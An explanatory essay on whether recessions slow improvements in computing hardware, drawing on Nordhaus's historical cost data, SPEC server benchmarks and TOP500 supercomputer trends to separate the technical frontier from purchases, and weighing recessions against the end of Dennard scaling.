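# Do improvements in computing hardware continue through economic recessions?

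## What would it mean for a recession to slow computing hardware?

Computing hardware means processors, memory and the machines that contain them. For more than a century, the amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in each equal period. Many forecasts, including forecasts of artificial intelligence, assume this trend will continue. Economies grow less evenly and sometimes shrink. When they do, customers put off purchases and companies look for budgets to cut, which could include the expensive development of new chips. Whether recessions disrupt the hardware trend is disputed.

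Steve Jurvetson, a venture capitalist, argues that progress in computing hardware does not depend on the economy. In 2009, and again in 2023, he published a chart of computing power per constant dollar that starts with mechanical calculators, and called the pace of innovation "exogenous to the economy", meaning caused by factors outside it. In his view, the Great Depression, the world wars and later recessions made no meaningful difference to the long-run trend, because a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. He grants that the sales and profits of computer companies fluctuate widely. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who drew the original chart, agrees. In a talk on the website of the documentary *Transcendent Man*, Kurzweil discusses the wars and the Depression and adds that the curve "has gone unscathed through the recent recession".

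The opposing view is that the trend depends on companies' investment, which they can stop. The historian Cyrus Mody, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, argues that if the world economy broke down or the market for microprocessors vanished, firms would have neither the capital nor the incentive to carry on. Gordon Moore, for whom Moore's Law is named, said that it was "really about economics". The newsletter article *Moore on Moore* describes a loop in which better chips enlarge the market, the larger market pays for research and factories, and those produce better chips. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, takes a middle position in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, arguing that progress is close to inevitable once a society makes microchips, but that its speed depends on economic conditions.

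Mody and Jurvetson could both be right, because Mody has a collapse in mind, while Jurvetson is talking about the downturns that actually happened.

### Recessions, slumps and Moore's law

A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts for months or longer. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the dates of recessions. Under the criteria in NBER's *Business Cycle Dating*, a fall confined to one sector does not count as a recession. The worst American recession on record ran from August 1929 to March 1933. The Great Recession ran from December 2007 to June 2009, and the latest ran from February to April 2020.

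A recession is a period when economic activity is falling, not one when it is low, as NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* points out. It ends when activity stops falling, which can be years before activity returns to its earlier peak. American payrolls did not pass their earlier peak until May 2014, almost five years after the Great Recession ended. Company budgets can stay tight for just as long.

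An industry slump is a narrower event, a fall in chip sales that can happen with or without a recession. Worldwide sales fell 8.2% in 2023, to $526.8 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Global Semiconductor Sales Decrease 8.2% in 2023; Market Rebounds Late in Year* (2024). The United States had no recession that year. Sales have since risen sharply, reaching $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as in all of 2023, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026).

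Moore's law began as a ten-year forecast. In 1965 Moore, then at the chipmaker Fairchild, saw that the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component was doubling every year. He projected that it would grow from 50 or 60 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years, which is what the term usually means today. By Moore's account, the popular figure of 18 months came from an Intel colleague, Dave House, who was talking about computer performance. People also use the name loosely for any exponential trend in computing, which causes some confusion here because component count, speed and price are different measures.

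The standard unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. One such operation might multiply two numbers with decimal points. Price-performance is the speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. A machine that runs at a trillion FLOP/s and costs $1,000 has a price-performance of a billion FLOP/s per dollar.

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. A quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years, so a two-year doubling time means growth by a factor of 1.41 in one year and 32 in ten. Charts of such growth normally use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upwards multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

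### Four things a recession might slow

Whether a recession slows computing hardware depends a good deal on which of four things one measures. The technical frontier is the best hardware on sale at a given date, however few people buy it. Price-performance is the amount of computing performance a dollar buys. Purchases are the hardware that buyers order. Installed computing power is the combined speed of all the machines in use, including old ones.

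An imaginary laboratory buys 1,000 servers a year and scraps each one after four years, so it always runs 4,000. The price of a server never changes, and the speed of new servers doubles every two years. If this year's model has a speed of 1, the three older models still in use have speeds of 0.71, 0.50 and 0.35, and the laboratory's total computing power is about 2,560. In a normal year, that total would rise by 41%, to 3,620.

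In a recession, the laboratory orders 500 servers instead of 1,000. The manufacturer finished the new model before the recession began and launches it on schedule at the usual price, so the technical frontier and price-performance both rise by 41%. The laboratory's installed power rises by only 14%, to about 2,910. If it keeps 500 of its oldest servers running for another year to fill the gap, installed power rises by 21%. The recession has slowed the growth of the laboratory's computing power, but not the improvement in the best available server.

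Price-performance can also improve without any advance at the frontier. For example, a manufacturer with too many unsold chips may cut prices by a fifth, which raises price-performance by a quarter even though the chips themselves have not improved.

Jurvetson's chart plots only the best price-performance at each date, so it would not show a laboratory halving its orders for ordinary machines. Jurvetson can therefore acknowledge the wild swings in sales without weakening the argument, but the argument is of limited use for predicting how much computing power the world will have, because that total depends heavily on spending. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by over 200%. If these are rounded to yearly factors of 2.4 and 3, capacity per dollar spent rose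 by only about a quarter a year, and bigger budgets account for roughly four-fifths of the growth in capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Three kinds of damage

Suppose that a recession does hold back the frontier itself. It matters a great deal what happens next.

Engineers may make up the time lost in a recession. A company might hold a finished design until customers return while its researchers continue working on the next one, and two years later the delay would no longer be noticeable. Or the delay may be permanent, with progress resuming at the old rate but every later machine coming out a year late. Laying off a research team could have this effect, because somebody still has to do the missing year's work. The most serious possibility is that the doubling time itself becomes permanently longer.

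With a two-year doubling time, a permanent delay of one year leaves hardware behind trend by a constant factor of 1.41. If the doubling time instead lengthens from two years to two and a half, the gap grows from a factor of 1.07 after one year to 1.41 after five, 2 after ten and 4 after twenty. The longer doubling time does more harm in the long run, but for the first five years it is harder to detect than the delay.

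The rate of hardware improvement can change. Kelly quotes Moore as saying "We changed the slope" about the chip industry's switch from a new manufacturing process every three years to one every two, which companies made to get ahead of competitors. Under pressure from smaller rivals, IBM decided in 1990 to raise the yearly improvement in the density of its hard disks from about 25% to 60%, and by the late 1990s the rate had passed 100%. Both changes sped up improvement, but if money and resolve can do that, a long shortage of them can presumably slow it down.

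In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil (2005) expects no lasting damage from recessions, for a reason that concerns the economy more than the technology. He treats recessions as a weak cycle on top of exponential growth, after which the economy "snaps back" to where it would have been anyway. Economists long held much the same view. The IMF's *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (2018) presents newer evidence against it, finding that growth usually returns to its old rate but without the extra burst needed to bring output back to its earlier trend. In a review of research on this "scarring", Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) note that output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for more than a decade after the global financial crisis.

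Blanchard, Cerutti and Summers (2015), in *Inflation and Activity*, counted how often each outcome occurs. For each of 122 recessions in 23 advanced countries, they extended the earlier output trend and compared it with actual output three to seven years after the recession ended. In their basic test, 29% of the recessions left no lasting gap (the pause made up), 40% left a stable gap (the shifted line), and 31% left a gap that kept widening (the changed slope). The recessions need not have caused all of these gaps because, as the economists note, people who expect slower growth cut their spending, and that can bring on a recession.

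Computing may well be hardier than the economy at large. But a snap-back is no longer something to assume, and Kurzweil's own equations would need more than a snap-back in any case. In the model, W stands for the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V for computing power per unit of cost, and N for the resources that society devotes to computing:

V = c₁W  and  dW/dt = c₂NV

Substituting the first equation into the second and dividing by W gives a knowledge growth rate of c₁c₂N, which is proportional to the resources in use at that moment. If N drops 20% below its normal path for one year and then fully recovers, the growth rate falls by a fifth for that year and then recovers too, but the missed growth is lost permanently unless resources later rise above their old path. At a two-year doubling time, the loss is a tenth of a doubling, a factor of 1.07, which puts hardware about ten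 weeks behind. Kurzweil's model therefore predicts that a recession that cuts spending on computing will cause a very small but lasting delay.

### What it would take to see a pause

Even a full year without progress would be hard to see on the famous chart, whose 2023 version spans nineteen powers of ten. With a two-year doubling time, hardware would end up behind by a factor of 1.41, or 0.15 of a power of ten. On a chart 19 centimetres tall, the line would shift by 1.5 millimetres, about the width of a printed dot.

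Even a complete halt in progress during a long recession would hardly show up on the chart. Kurzweil puts the doubling time early in the twentieth century at three years. If progress had stopped for all 43 months of the 1929–33 contraction, the line would have fallen below its trend by a factor of 2.3, which is less than 2% of the chart's height, and detecting even that would require good data on the machines of the period. The smoothness of the curve rules out a lost decade or two, but not the sort of damage that a recession might plausibly do.

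The delay between designing a chip and selling it also makes a recession's effects harder to detect. Staniford (2010), in *Did the Great Recession Slow Moore's Law?*, puts the time needed to design a chip and bring it to market at 18 to 24 months. Mark Kryder, chief technical officer of the disk maker Seagate, gave Kelly a similar range of one to two years. By Staniford's estimate, work on a processor that went on sale in December 2008, during the Great Recession, would have started between December 2006 and June 2007, before the recession began. Decisions to start or cancel designs during the recession would have affected which products went on sale between roughly mid-2009 and mid-2011. Steady launches during a recession therefore show that companies did not hold back finished products, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies cut design work.

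A useful test needs several readings a year from comparable machines on an unchanging benchmark, which is a standard set of programs for timing computers. Staniford used the quarterly results that manufacturers submit to the benchmark organisation SPEC and expressed them as the number of doublings since a starting date. On that scale, losing a year's progress would put the results half a doubling below trend, which is easy to see.

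A pause caused by a recession is also easy to confuse with the normal gap between chip generations. Staniford observes that progress comes in spurts when a new generation appears, with plateaus of a few quarters in between. If each generation doubles the speed and arrives every two years, then a year after a launch the best machine on sale is a factor of 1.41 behind a smooth trend, even though progress has not slowed. A real pause would show up as a longer wait between launches, such as three years instead of the usual two, or as a smaller gain from the new generation.

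The choice of trend line matters as much as the data. Blanchard and his co-authors project each trend from figures that end at least two years before the recession, so that they don't mistake a boom for normal growth. They also reject smoothing methods that use data from both sides of the recession, because the weak later figures would lower the trend and hide the damage. Fitting a single straight line to a century of data points has the same flaw.

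A clear gap would not by itself show that the recession caused it. *Moore on Moore* dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, which let manufacturers keep raising chip speeds. A slowdown in the years after 2007 might therefore come from physics, the recession or both. Comparing chips with hard disks is one way to distinguish these causes. Kryder told Kelly that disks and chips rely on different physics and manufacturing processes, so a limit on transistors should not slow disks, whereas a shortage of money could slow both.

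## Did computing improve steadily through the Great Depression?

The Great Depression is the best example that Jurvetson and Kurzweil have. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933 and thousands of banks failed, yet on Kurzweil's chart computing kept getting cheaper. If hardware kept improving through that, ordinary recessions should hardly affect it. But the chart has little data on the calculating machines of the period, so it is weak evidence that they improved steadily.

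The economist William Nordhaus (2007) assembled a more careful record in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. It covers 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compares them with arithmetic done by hand. Over that span the inflation-adjusted cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, nearly all of it after the Second World War began.

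### A clerk as the unit of measurement

Computing power is measured relative to a person calculating with a pencil. Someone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two such numbers in 80 seconds has a computing power of one.

Nordhaus used different measures for different periods because modern test programs can't run on adding machines. For machines built before about 1944, the rating depends mainly on how fast they add. For the next three decades, it comes largely from a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which also accounts for memory, the length of the numbers a machine handles, and the time it needs to take in data and print results. Later ratings use counts of instructions per second and, from the 1980s, benchmark programs such as those of SPEC. Nordhaus converted each measure into the next to form a single series.

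An error at any link would carry through to all the later machines. To check for this, Nordhaus used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec that applies to pencils and processors alike:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

Moravec's formula divides the information handled in each operation by the average time for a mix of seven additions to one multiplication. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on plain arithmetic, and it performed a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula and 410 billion times by the chain of benchmarks. The two estimates differ by 15%, which is very small compared with the size of the improvement.

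The cost of a computation includes the machine and the expense of running it. Nordhaus charges 10% of the purchase price a year for interest and another 10% for wear, and assumes 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 machine therefore costs $200 a year, or ten cents an hour, before operating costs. He divides the total hourly cost by the machine's computing power to get the cost of a unit of computing, then uses a price index to convert it to constant dollars.

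Nordhaus expresses most growth rates in logarithmic terms, and the rates below are also logarithmic unless noted otherwise. A cost that falls at a logarithmic rate of 69% a year halves every year, and one that falls at 35% halves every two years.

### The machines of the 1930s

Nordhaus and a research assistant found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, but considered the price and performance figures reasonably reliable for only 12 of them. Estimates of the early machines' speed differ by up to a factor of three.

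The statistical methods then obscure any effect of the Depression. The table of typical machines by period gives a single median for 1900 to 1939, so machines from 1905 and 1935 count towards the same figure. The regression, which fits trend lines to the costs of individual machines, uses one slope for all the years before 1945 and a separate slope for each decade after.

The trend before the 1940s is almost flat. Nordhaus puts the gains in this period at around 3% a year, probably close to the average for the whole economy, but much of this came from replacing pencil calculations with the first machines. From the late nineteenth century to the 1900–39 group, the cost of computing fell by only 1.1% a year. In the regression, the cost fell by 0.6% a year before 1945, with a standard error of 1.0, so the data are consistent with no progress at all. An earlier version of the study, *The Progress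 of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), estimated that costs rose by 1.5% a year before 1940, but this estimate was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The trend was so slow that the Depression could have interrupted very little improvement. If improvement had stopped completely throughout the 1929–33 contraction, costs would have ended up only 2% above trend at the regression's rate of improvement, or 11% above it at a rate of 3% a year. Neither gap would be visible in data with errors of up to a factor of three.

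The 2002 version lists individual machines, and only five of them date from the 1930s. The table below compares the cost per unit of computing power of these five with that of a 1907 tabulator, an electrical machine that added numbers from punched cards.

| Machine | Year | Additions per second | Cost per unit of power (1907 tabulator = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Tabulator | 1907 | 3 | 1 |
| IBM Type 601 | 1933 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
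| Marchant Model M | 1935 | 0.3 | 10 |
| Zuse Z1 | 1938 | 0.3 | 38 |
| Bell Labs Model I | 1939 | 10 | 22 |
| Zuse Z2 | 1939 | not listed | 12 |
| Atanasoff-Berry Computer | 1942 | 30 | 0.4 |

The list has no machines from 1930 to 1932, when the economy was collapsing. Every machine from later in the decade had worse price-performance than the 1907 tabulator, and the first to improve on it was the Atanasoff-Berry Computer of 1942. So even counting only the best price-performance available, as Kurzweil and Jurvetson do, the list has no new record for 35 years. That period includes the boom of the 1920s, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the Depression.

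The ratings do miss some real improvements. The Marchant, a desk calculator, multiplied five times as fast as the 1919 Victor adding machine, but the two have the same rating because Nordhaus scored both on addition alone. These figures also depend little on the price of the machine, which accounts for only 7% of the Marchant's cost per unit of power. The rest is operating cost, so a manufacturer could have halved the price of a desk calculator in 1935 with almost no effect on the series.

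Computing power per worker grew much faster than price-performance. Nordhaus estimates that American workers had about 0.001 units of computing power per hour worked in 1900 and about one unit by the middle of the century. Most of the early growth must have come from businesses buying more machines, since the machines improved so little. A depression could have interrupted this growth, but the estimate has no figures between 1900 and mid-century, and a count of machines produced stops at 1920.

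In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) describes much faster progress, with mechanical and electromechanical calculators raising the speed of calculation a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. At that rate, 17% a year, the same halt would leave hardware behind by a factor of 1.9. Nordhaus finds perhaps a tenfold improvement from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s. He began with Moravec's data, but found little documentation and some inaccuracies, so he checked the data against original sources. Kurzweil's chart also draws on Moravec's data, which *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm, Calculations* lists among its sources. The part of the chart that is supposed to show computing improving steadily through the Depression therefore rests partly on figures that Nordhaus had reason to correct.

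### Invention during the Depression

Prices can understate how inventive a decade was, because a new kind of machine is often expensive at first. The German engineer Konrad Zuse's Z1 was very poor value as a calculator, but unlike the adding machines that calculated more cheaply, it was programmable. Bell Labs finished a calculator based on telephone relays in 1939. According to Nordhaus, engineers and scientists had developed the main elements of the computer revolution by around the start of the Second World War. Some of that work took place while the economy was still depressed.

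The economic historian Alexander Field argues that this was typical of the period. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), he proposed that the years from 1929 to 1941 were more technologically progressive than any comparable period in American economic history. His main evidence is total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. Output was far higher in 1941 than in 1929, although businesses used little more of either input, and Field attributes the difference to better technology and organisation. The number of scientists and engineers doing research in American manufacturing more than doubled between 1933 and 1940.

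Field's argument makes it plausible that calculating machines improved too, but provides almost no direct evidence. Nordhaus estimates that office equipment, including the first computers, made up only 0.1% of the American capital stock in 1945. The industry's productivity could have stayed flat or doubled over the decade without noticeably changing the national figures. The choice of end years also matters, since the country was already rearming by 1941.

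*Did Bank Distress Stifle Innovation during the Great Depression?* (Ramana Nanda and Tom Nicholas, 2014) compared companies with research laboratories across counties with different levels of bank failure. During the Depression, companies in counties with more distressed banks patented less, and their patents were of lower quality, especially in industries that needed a lot of capital. The national damage was limited because many of the most research-intensive companies were in places with sounder banks or in industries that needed less capital.

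*Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Tania Babina, Asaf Bernstein and Filippo Mezzanotti, 2023) compares patenting by independent inventors with patenting by companies. In the areas the crisis hit hardest, independent inventors' patenting fell sharply and stayed low for years, mostly because they had lost access to finance. The decline was greatest among lower-quality patents. Large companies in the same areas patented more than before and hired some inventors who might otherwise have worked alone.

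Together these studies show that a financial crisis can stop some people from inventing while the total amount of invention holds up reasonably well. Bell Labs and IBM were the kind of large organisation that came through best, which may partly explain why work on calculating machines continued. However, neither study is specifically about computing, and patent counts do not measure whether computation became cheaper. Both studies also compare hard-hit places with less affected ones, so they would not detect a fall in invention that was the same size everywhere.

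### The break around 1944

The cost of computing abruptly began to fall much faster in the 1940s. Nordhaus estimated the date of the change with a Chow test, which checks whether two trend lines fit the data better than one. The most likely year was 1944, although neighbouring years fit almost as well. Costs had been falling by less than 1% a year, and for the next ten years they fell by 45% a year.

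The cause was a switch from electromechanical parts to vacuum tubes. The electromechanical Harvard Mark I, completed in 1944, performed about three additions a second. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, performed 5,000 a second in 1946. In the 2002 list, ENIAC's cost per unit of computing power is less than 1/200 of the Mark I's.

The biggest change of slope in the whole record happened during a world war, which counts against Jurvetson's claim that the world wars did not affect the trend. Armies paid for several of the early electronic machines, and economists have since used wartime production as a natural experiment to study what makes costs fall. The change was an acceleration, so it does not show that a recession would slow computing. But if a surge in government demand helped steepen the curve, then events outside the industry do affect it.

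The break also bears on Kurzweil's claim in *Turing’s Prophecy* that every calculator and computer since 1890 would form "an essentially straight line" on a logarithmic chart. Ilkka Tuomi criticized such claims in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*. He argued that Moore's law had never described the industry accurately, and that it survived because people kept changing its meaning and picking data to suit. Moore changed it from a claim about the most economical chips to one about the most complex, and by the 1990s other people had made it a claim about computing power at a fixed cost.

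One of Tuomi's examples is Moore's 1975 review of his ten-year forecast. Larger chips and smaller components together explained an increase of about 640 times in components per chip since 1959, when a chip held a single transistor. Moore credited the remaining factor of 100 to clever design, which brought the total to 64,000 components, almost exactly as forecast. But the actual chip in the example was a 16,384-bit memory device that Intel sold for only a few months.

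Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in *Exponential Growth an Illusion?* (2003), arguing that Tuomi's figures still showed exponential growth and that the dispute was about how fast it was. He added that Moore's law concerned only integrated circuits, the latest in a series of technologies on a much longer curve.

Nordhaus's data support Kurzweil's trend in the decades just before the chip, when computers ran on vacuum tubes and single transistors and costs were already falling by more than 40% a year. The data do not support his straight line back to 1890. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, a statistical analysis of six long-running trends, does not support that line either, because the study found that doubling times had shrunk in every one. Kurzweil has also described the curve as steepening over time, which fits better, although in Nordhaus's series most of the steepening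 came suddenly in the 1940s.

Tuomi's economic argument also holds up, and it matters more for recessions. Tuomi argues that chips advanced for decades with little regard to what users needed, because the supply of new technology set the pace and always found buyers. Jurvetson could agree with nearly all of this, since it would explain why recessions did so little damage. But Jurvetson expects the pattern to last, while Tuomi thought it came from unusual economic conditions that were already changing.

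### The slow decade after 1975

The Depression may be a poor test because progress was already slow. The decades after 1945 should be a better one, because costs were falling fast and there are far more machines to compare. The table shows Nordhaus's estimates alongside the number of months the United States spent in recession, based on NBER's dates.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic) | Time for cost to halve | Months of recession |
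|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years | 29 |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years | 18 |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years | 24 |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years | 25 |
| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years | 8 |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8 |

Recessions do not readily explain the slow progress in the decade after 1975. That decade did begin at the end of a severe downturn, and it included a brief recession in 1980 and another severe one from July 1981 to November 1982. The two fastest periods also had the fewest months of recession. But the first decade in the table had more recession than any other, and progress was twice as fast as after 1975. The decade before 1975 also had almost as much recession as the slow decade.

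The slowdown is also too large for the recessions alone to explain. If costs had kept falling at the earlier rate of 36% a year, they would have been 4.3 times lower by 1985 than they were. If progress had stopped completely during the 25 months of recession and otherwise continued at 36%, costs would have ended up 2.1 times higher than the earlier trend, which is only about half of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. To explain the rest, the recessions would need to have held back research for years after they ended.

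Nordhaus could not determine when the slowdown happened or why. In the regression, it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, with a t-statistic of 1.9. The regression dates the slowdown to 1975–85, the text of the 2007 article dates it to the 1970s, and a comparison of typical machines shows progress already slowing in the 1960s. In the 2002 version, Nordhaus found that computing power per dollar grew by about 30% a year in ordinary percentage terms through both the 1960s and the 1970s, and by 70% a year in the 1980s. The United States had no recession between February 1961 and December 1969, so a slowdown that began in those years needs another explanation. Growth was also faster in the 1980s even though that decade began with two recessions.

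A change in the mix of machines may be part of the explanation. Around 1980, buyers could choose between mainframes, minicomputers and the first home computers, which differed greatly in computing power per dollar. In the 2002 list, the VAX 785 minicomputer of 1985 cost 33 times as much per unit of computing power as that year's IBM PC/AT. The regression gives every machine equal weight, so a sample with many expensive minicomputers makes progress look slower than it was among the best-value machines.

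The best-value machines on the list show a different history. The cheapest computing of 1984, on the Apple Macintosh, cost 23 times less than the cheapest of 1975, a fall of 35% a year. That is about the same as the average for the decade before the supposed slowdown. The long gap between records came earlier. The IBM 360/44 of 1966 kept the record for eight years, until the Altair, a computer that hobbyists assembled from a kit, beat it in 1974. These records depend on a few machines and on which ones Nordhaus included, so they are weak evidence for any particular date. Still, they do not suggest that the recessions of 1980 and 1981–82 stopped the best machines from improving.

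The IBM PC cost less than half as much per unit of computing power as the previous record holder on the list, the Commodore PET of 1977. IBM's engineers did most of the work on it in the twelve months before its release in August 1981, during the short recovery between two recessions. The second recession had begun only a month before the release, so the release date is not good evidence of progress during a recession.

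## Did the recession of 2007–2009 slow computers down?

The Great Recession is the best-documented test of whether computers keep improving through a recession. By 2007 manufacturers were submitting standard benchmark results every quarter, and researchers had been ranking the world's 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. The two records seem to conflict, because the best ordinary servers kept improving quickly through the recession, while supercomputers began to fall behind their old trend in 2008 and never caught up.

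### Servers

Staniford's *Did the Great Recession Slow Moore's Law?* covers servers with two processors, which were the standard type in data centres. For each quarter from mid-2006 to mid-2010, Staniford took Intel's and AMD's best results on SPEC CPU2006, a set of test programs drawn from real applications. Each company has one series for whole-number arithmetic and one for floating-point arithmetic. The scores measure throughput, the amount of work a server finishes in a given time.

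Over the four years, the scores rose by factors of 8.2 to 10.25, with average doubling times between 13.5 and 15.2 months. At that pace, a year without progress would have left the servers 0.8 to 0.9 of a doubling behind, and the charts show no such dip during the recession or just after it. AMD fell well behind Intel, then caught up in one jump at the start of 2010. The recession alone doesn't explain that lag, because Intel was selling into the same economy.

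The data record speed but not price, so a server that was twice as fast and cost twice as much would count as a doubling. They include only the best result from each quarter, which shows the technical frontier but not what people bought. They also end partway through the third quarter of 2010, so they cover only a little more than half of the period from mid-2009 to mid-2011, when the effects of cancelled designs would have shown up.

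Throughput also overstates how much processors improved in those years. A core is the part of a processor that runs a program, and manufacturers were putting more cores on each chip. By 2010 AMD was selling a processor with twelve. Extra cores let a server do more jobs at once without finishing any single job sooner. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, followed SPEC scores up to the early 2020s and found that the time needed for a single task began to improve more slowly after 2005, while throughput kept roughly its old pace until about 2015.

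That later data makes it unlikely that a large slowdown began just after Staniford's series ended. It can't rule out a short delay, because Coyle and Hampton fitted one straight line to the decade from 2005 to 2015.

Staniford accepted that a bad enough downturn would interrupt Moore's law, but thought it would have to be significantly worse than this one. In a comment under the article, Staniford recalled seeing clear drops in patent filings after major economic setbacks, and suspected that companies gave up the patents that mattered least. Babina and her colleagues' findings on independent inventors in the Depression fit this.

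### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. In July 2015, The Next Platform, a news site about high-end computing, reported that the speed of the slowest machine on the list, in 500th place, grew by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008 and by 55% a year afterwards. Its doubling time therefore rose from 13 months to 19.

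A growth rate of 55% is still fast, but the shortfall compounds. After eight years, the gap between the old trend and the new one is:

(1.90 ÷ 1.55)⁸ ≈ 5.1

The 500th machine was therefore about five times slower than it would have been at the old rate. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, who run the list, made a similar comparison for an eleven-year period in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (2015). Performance grew about 1,000-fold in that time at the pre-2008 rate, but would grow only about 100-fold at the later rate.

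Machines also stayed on the list longer. Their average age rose from 7.6 months to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013, according to The Next Platform's report on the June 2019 list. Feldman (2017), in *TOP500 Meanderings*, noted that the average stay had tripled since 2008 and concluded that owners were almost certainly keeping their machines longer.

Some of this change follows from slower growth alone. A machine drops off the list when the entry speed overtakes it, so it stays longer when that speed grows more slowly, even if no owner changes plans. A machine that starts at three times the entry speed lasts 1.7 years if that speed grows by 90% a year and 2.5 years if it grows by 55%, an increase of just under half, well short of a tripling. Starting the comparison in 2008 also exaggerates the change. Feldman put the 2017 figure at about double the historical average, so turnover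 in 2008 was unusually quick.

### Smaller machines with equally good processors

A supercomputer can be faster than its predecessor because it has better processors or more of them. Strohmaier and his colleagues separated these effects by counting sockets, the places where processors plug in. They used only newly listed machines and left out those with special processors, such as graphics chips. The table shows yearly growth before and after 2008. The rates for the fastest machine come from their list of the top machine each November from 1993 to 2014.

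| | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 500th machine | 91% | 55% |
| Speed per processor | 45% | 45% |
| Processors per new machine | 29% | 7% |
| Speed of the fastest machine | 83% | 77% |

The product of the two middle rows nearly equals the first row. Multiplying 1.45 by 1.29 gives 1.87, close to the old growth factor of 1.91, and multiplying 1.45 by 1.07 gives 1.55. Over eight years, the slower growth in the number of processors alone produces a 4.5-fold gap, which is most of the fivefold shortfall.

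This largely removes the conflict with Staniford's result. The processors in new supercomputers kept improving at the same rate through the recession and for years after it, as the best servers did, but the number of processors buyers put into each machine changed. Staniford measured the technical frontier, whereas 500th place on the TOP500 list depends heavily on purchases.

Growth in the speed of the fastest machine hardly slowed before 2014, which fits the same reading. A few governments were still willing to pay for ever larger systems, and the technology was good enough to build them. The slowdown came from less ambitious buyers, at least at first.

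### Why buyers held back

The recession is an obvious possible cause of the slowdown. Jack Dongarra, who helped to found the list, told The Next Platform in 2015 that the slowdown reflected cutbacks and austerity, especially in Europe and the United States, and doubted that centres were simply waiting for new types of machine. He also co-wrote the paper that traced the slowdown to the number of processors. The two views are compatible, since a centre with less money buys fewer processors.

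The order of events partly supports this. The speed of the 500th machine fell below its trend in June 2008, and the combined speed of all 500 machines fell below its trend in June 2013. *Green HPC* (2024), a separate analysis of the TOP500 data, also finds a clear break in average performance in the second half of 2013. Companies own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, while public laboratories own most of those at the top. Companies might well have cut spending as soon as the recession began, and governments a few years later, when they turned to reducing their deficits.

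June 2008 is a little early for the recession to have caused the slowdown, though. Owners have to order, install and test a supercomputer before they can submit a result, so many decisions behind that list came before the recession. The first shortfall was very slight, and the new trend took several more years to become clear. Nobody can date the slowdown precisely enough to tell whether its cause came before or after the recession began in December 2007.

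A bigger problem with blaming the recession is how long the slowdown has lasted. If budgets were cut temporarily, supercomputers should stay behind their earlier trend by a fixed factor once budgets recover. Instead the gap kept widening through the American expansion of the 2010s. In *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, Feldman (2016) dismissed the recession as an explanation because it was "essentially over". Growth has slowed further since then. The 500th machine ran at 165 trillion FLOP/s in 2015 and, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), at 2,660 trillion in June 2026, an increase of about 29% a year.

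#### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier has blamed a lasting change in the technology, the end of Dennard scaling. This is a rule from 1974 under which a chip of a given size uses the same power however many transistors it holds, as *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) explains. The power a transistor uses as it switches is proportional to:

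capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's length, width and voltage by a factor of 1.4. Its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) also falls by a factor of 1.4, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. Its power use is proportional to capacitance times switching frequency times voltage squared. The changes in capacitance and frequency cancel out, so the lower voltage halves the power. Buyers therefore got chips with twice as many transistors in the same area, each running 40% faster, for no extra electricity.

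The rule depended on lowering the voltage each time transistors shrank. A transistor needs a minimum voltage to switch properly, and very small ones leak current even when they are off. Engineers could not reduce the minimum voltage or the leakage in proportion to size. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks as before, each transistor uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power and overheats. Manufacturers responded by holding frequencies roughly steady and adding cores.

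Dennard scaling ended before the recession, between 2004 and 2007 by most estimates. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because of the heat, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Unlike a recession, the end of Dennard scaling was permanent, so it could explain a slowdown that never ended.

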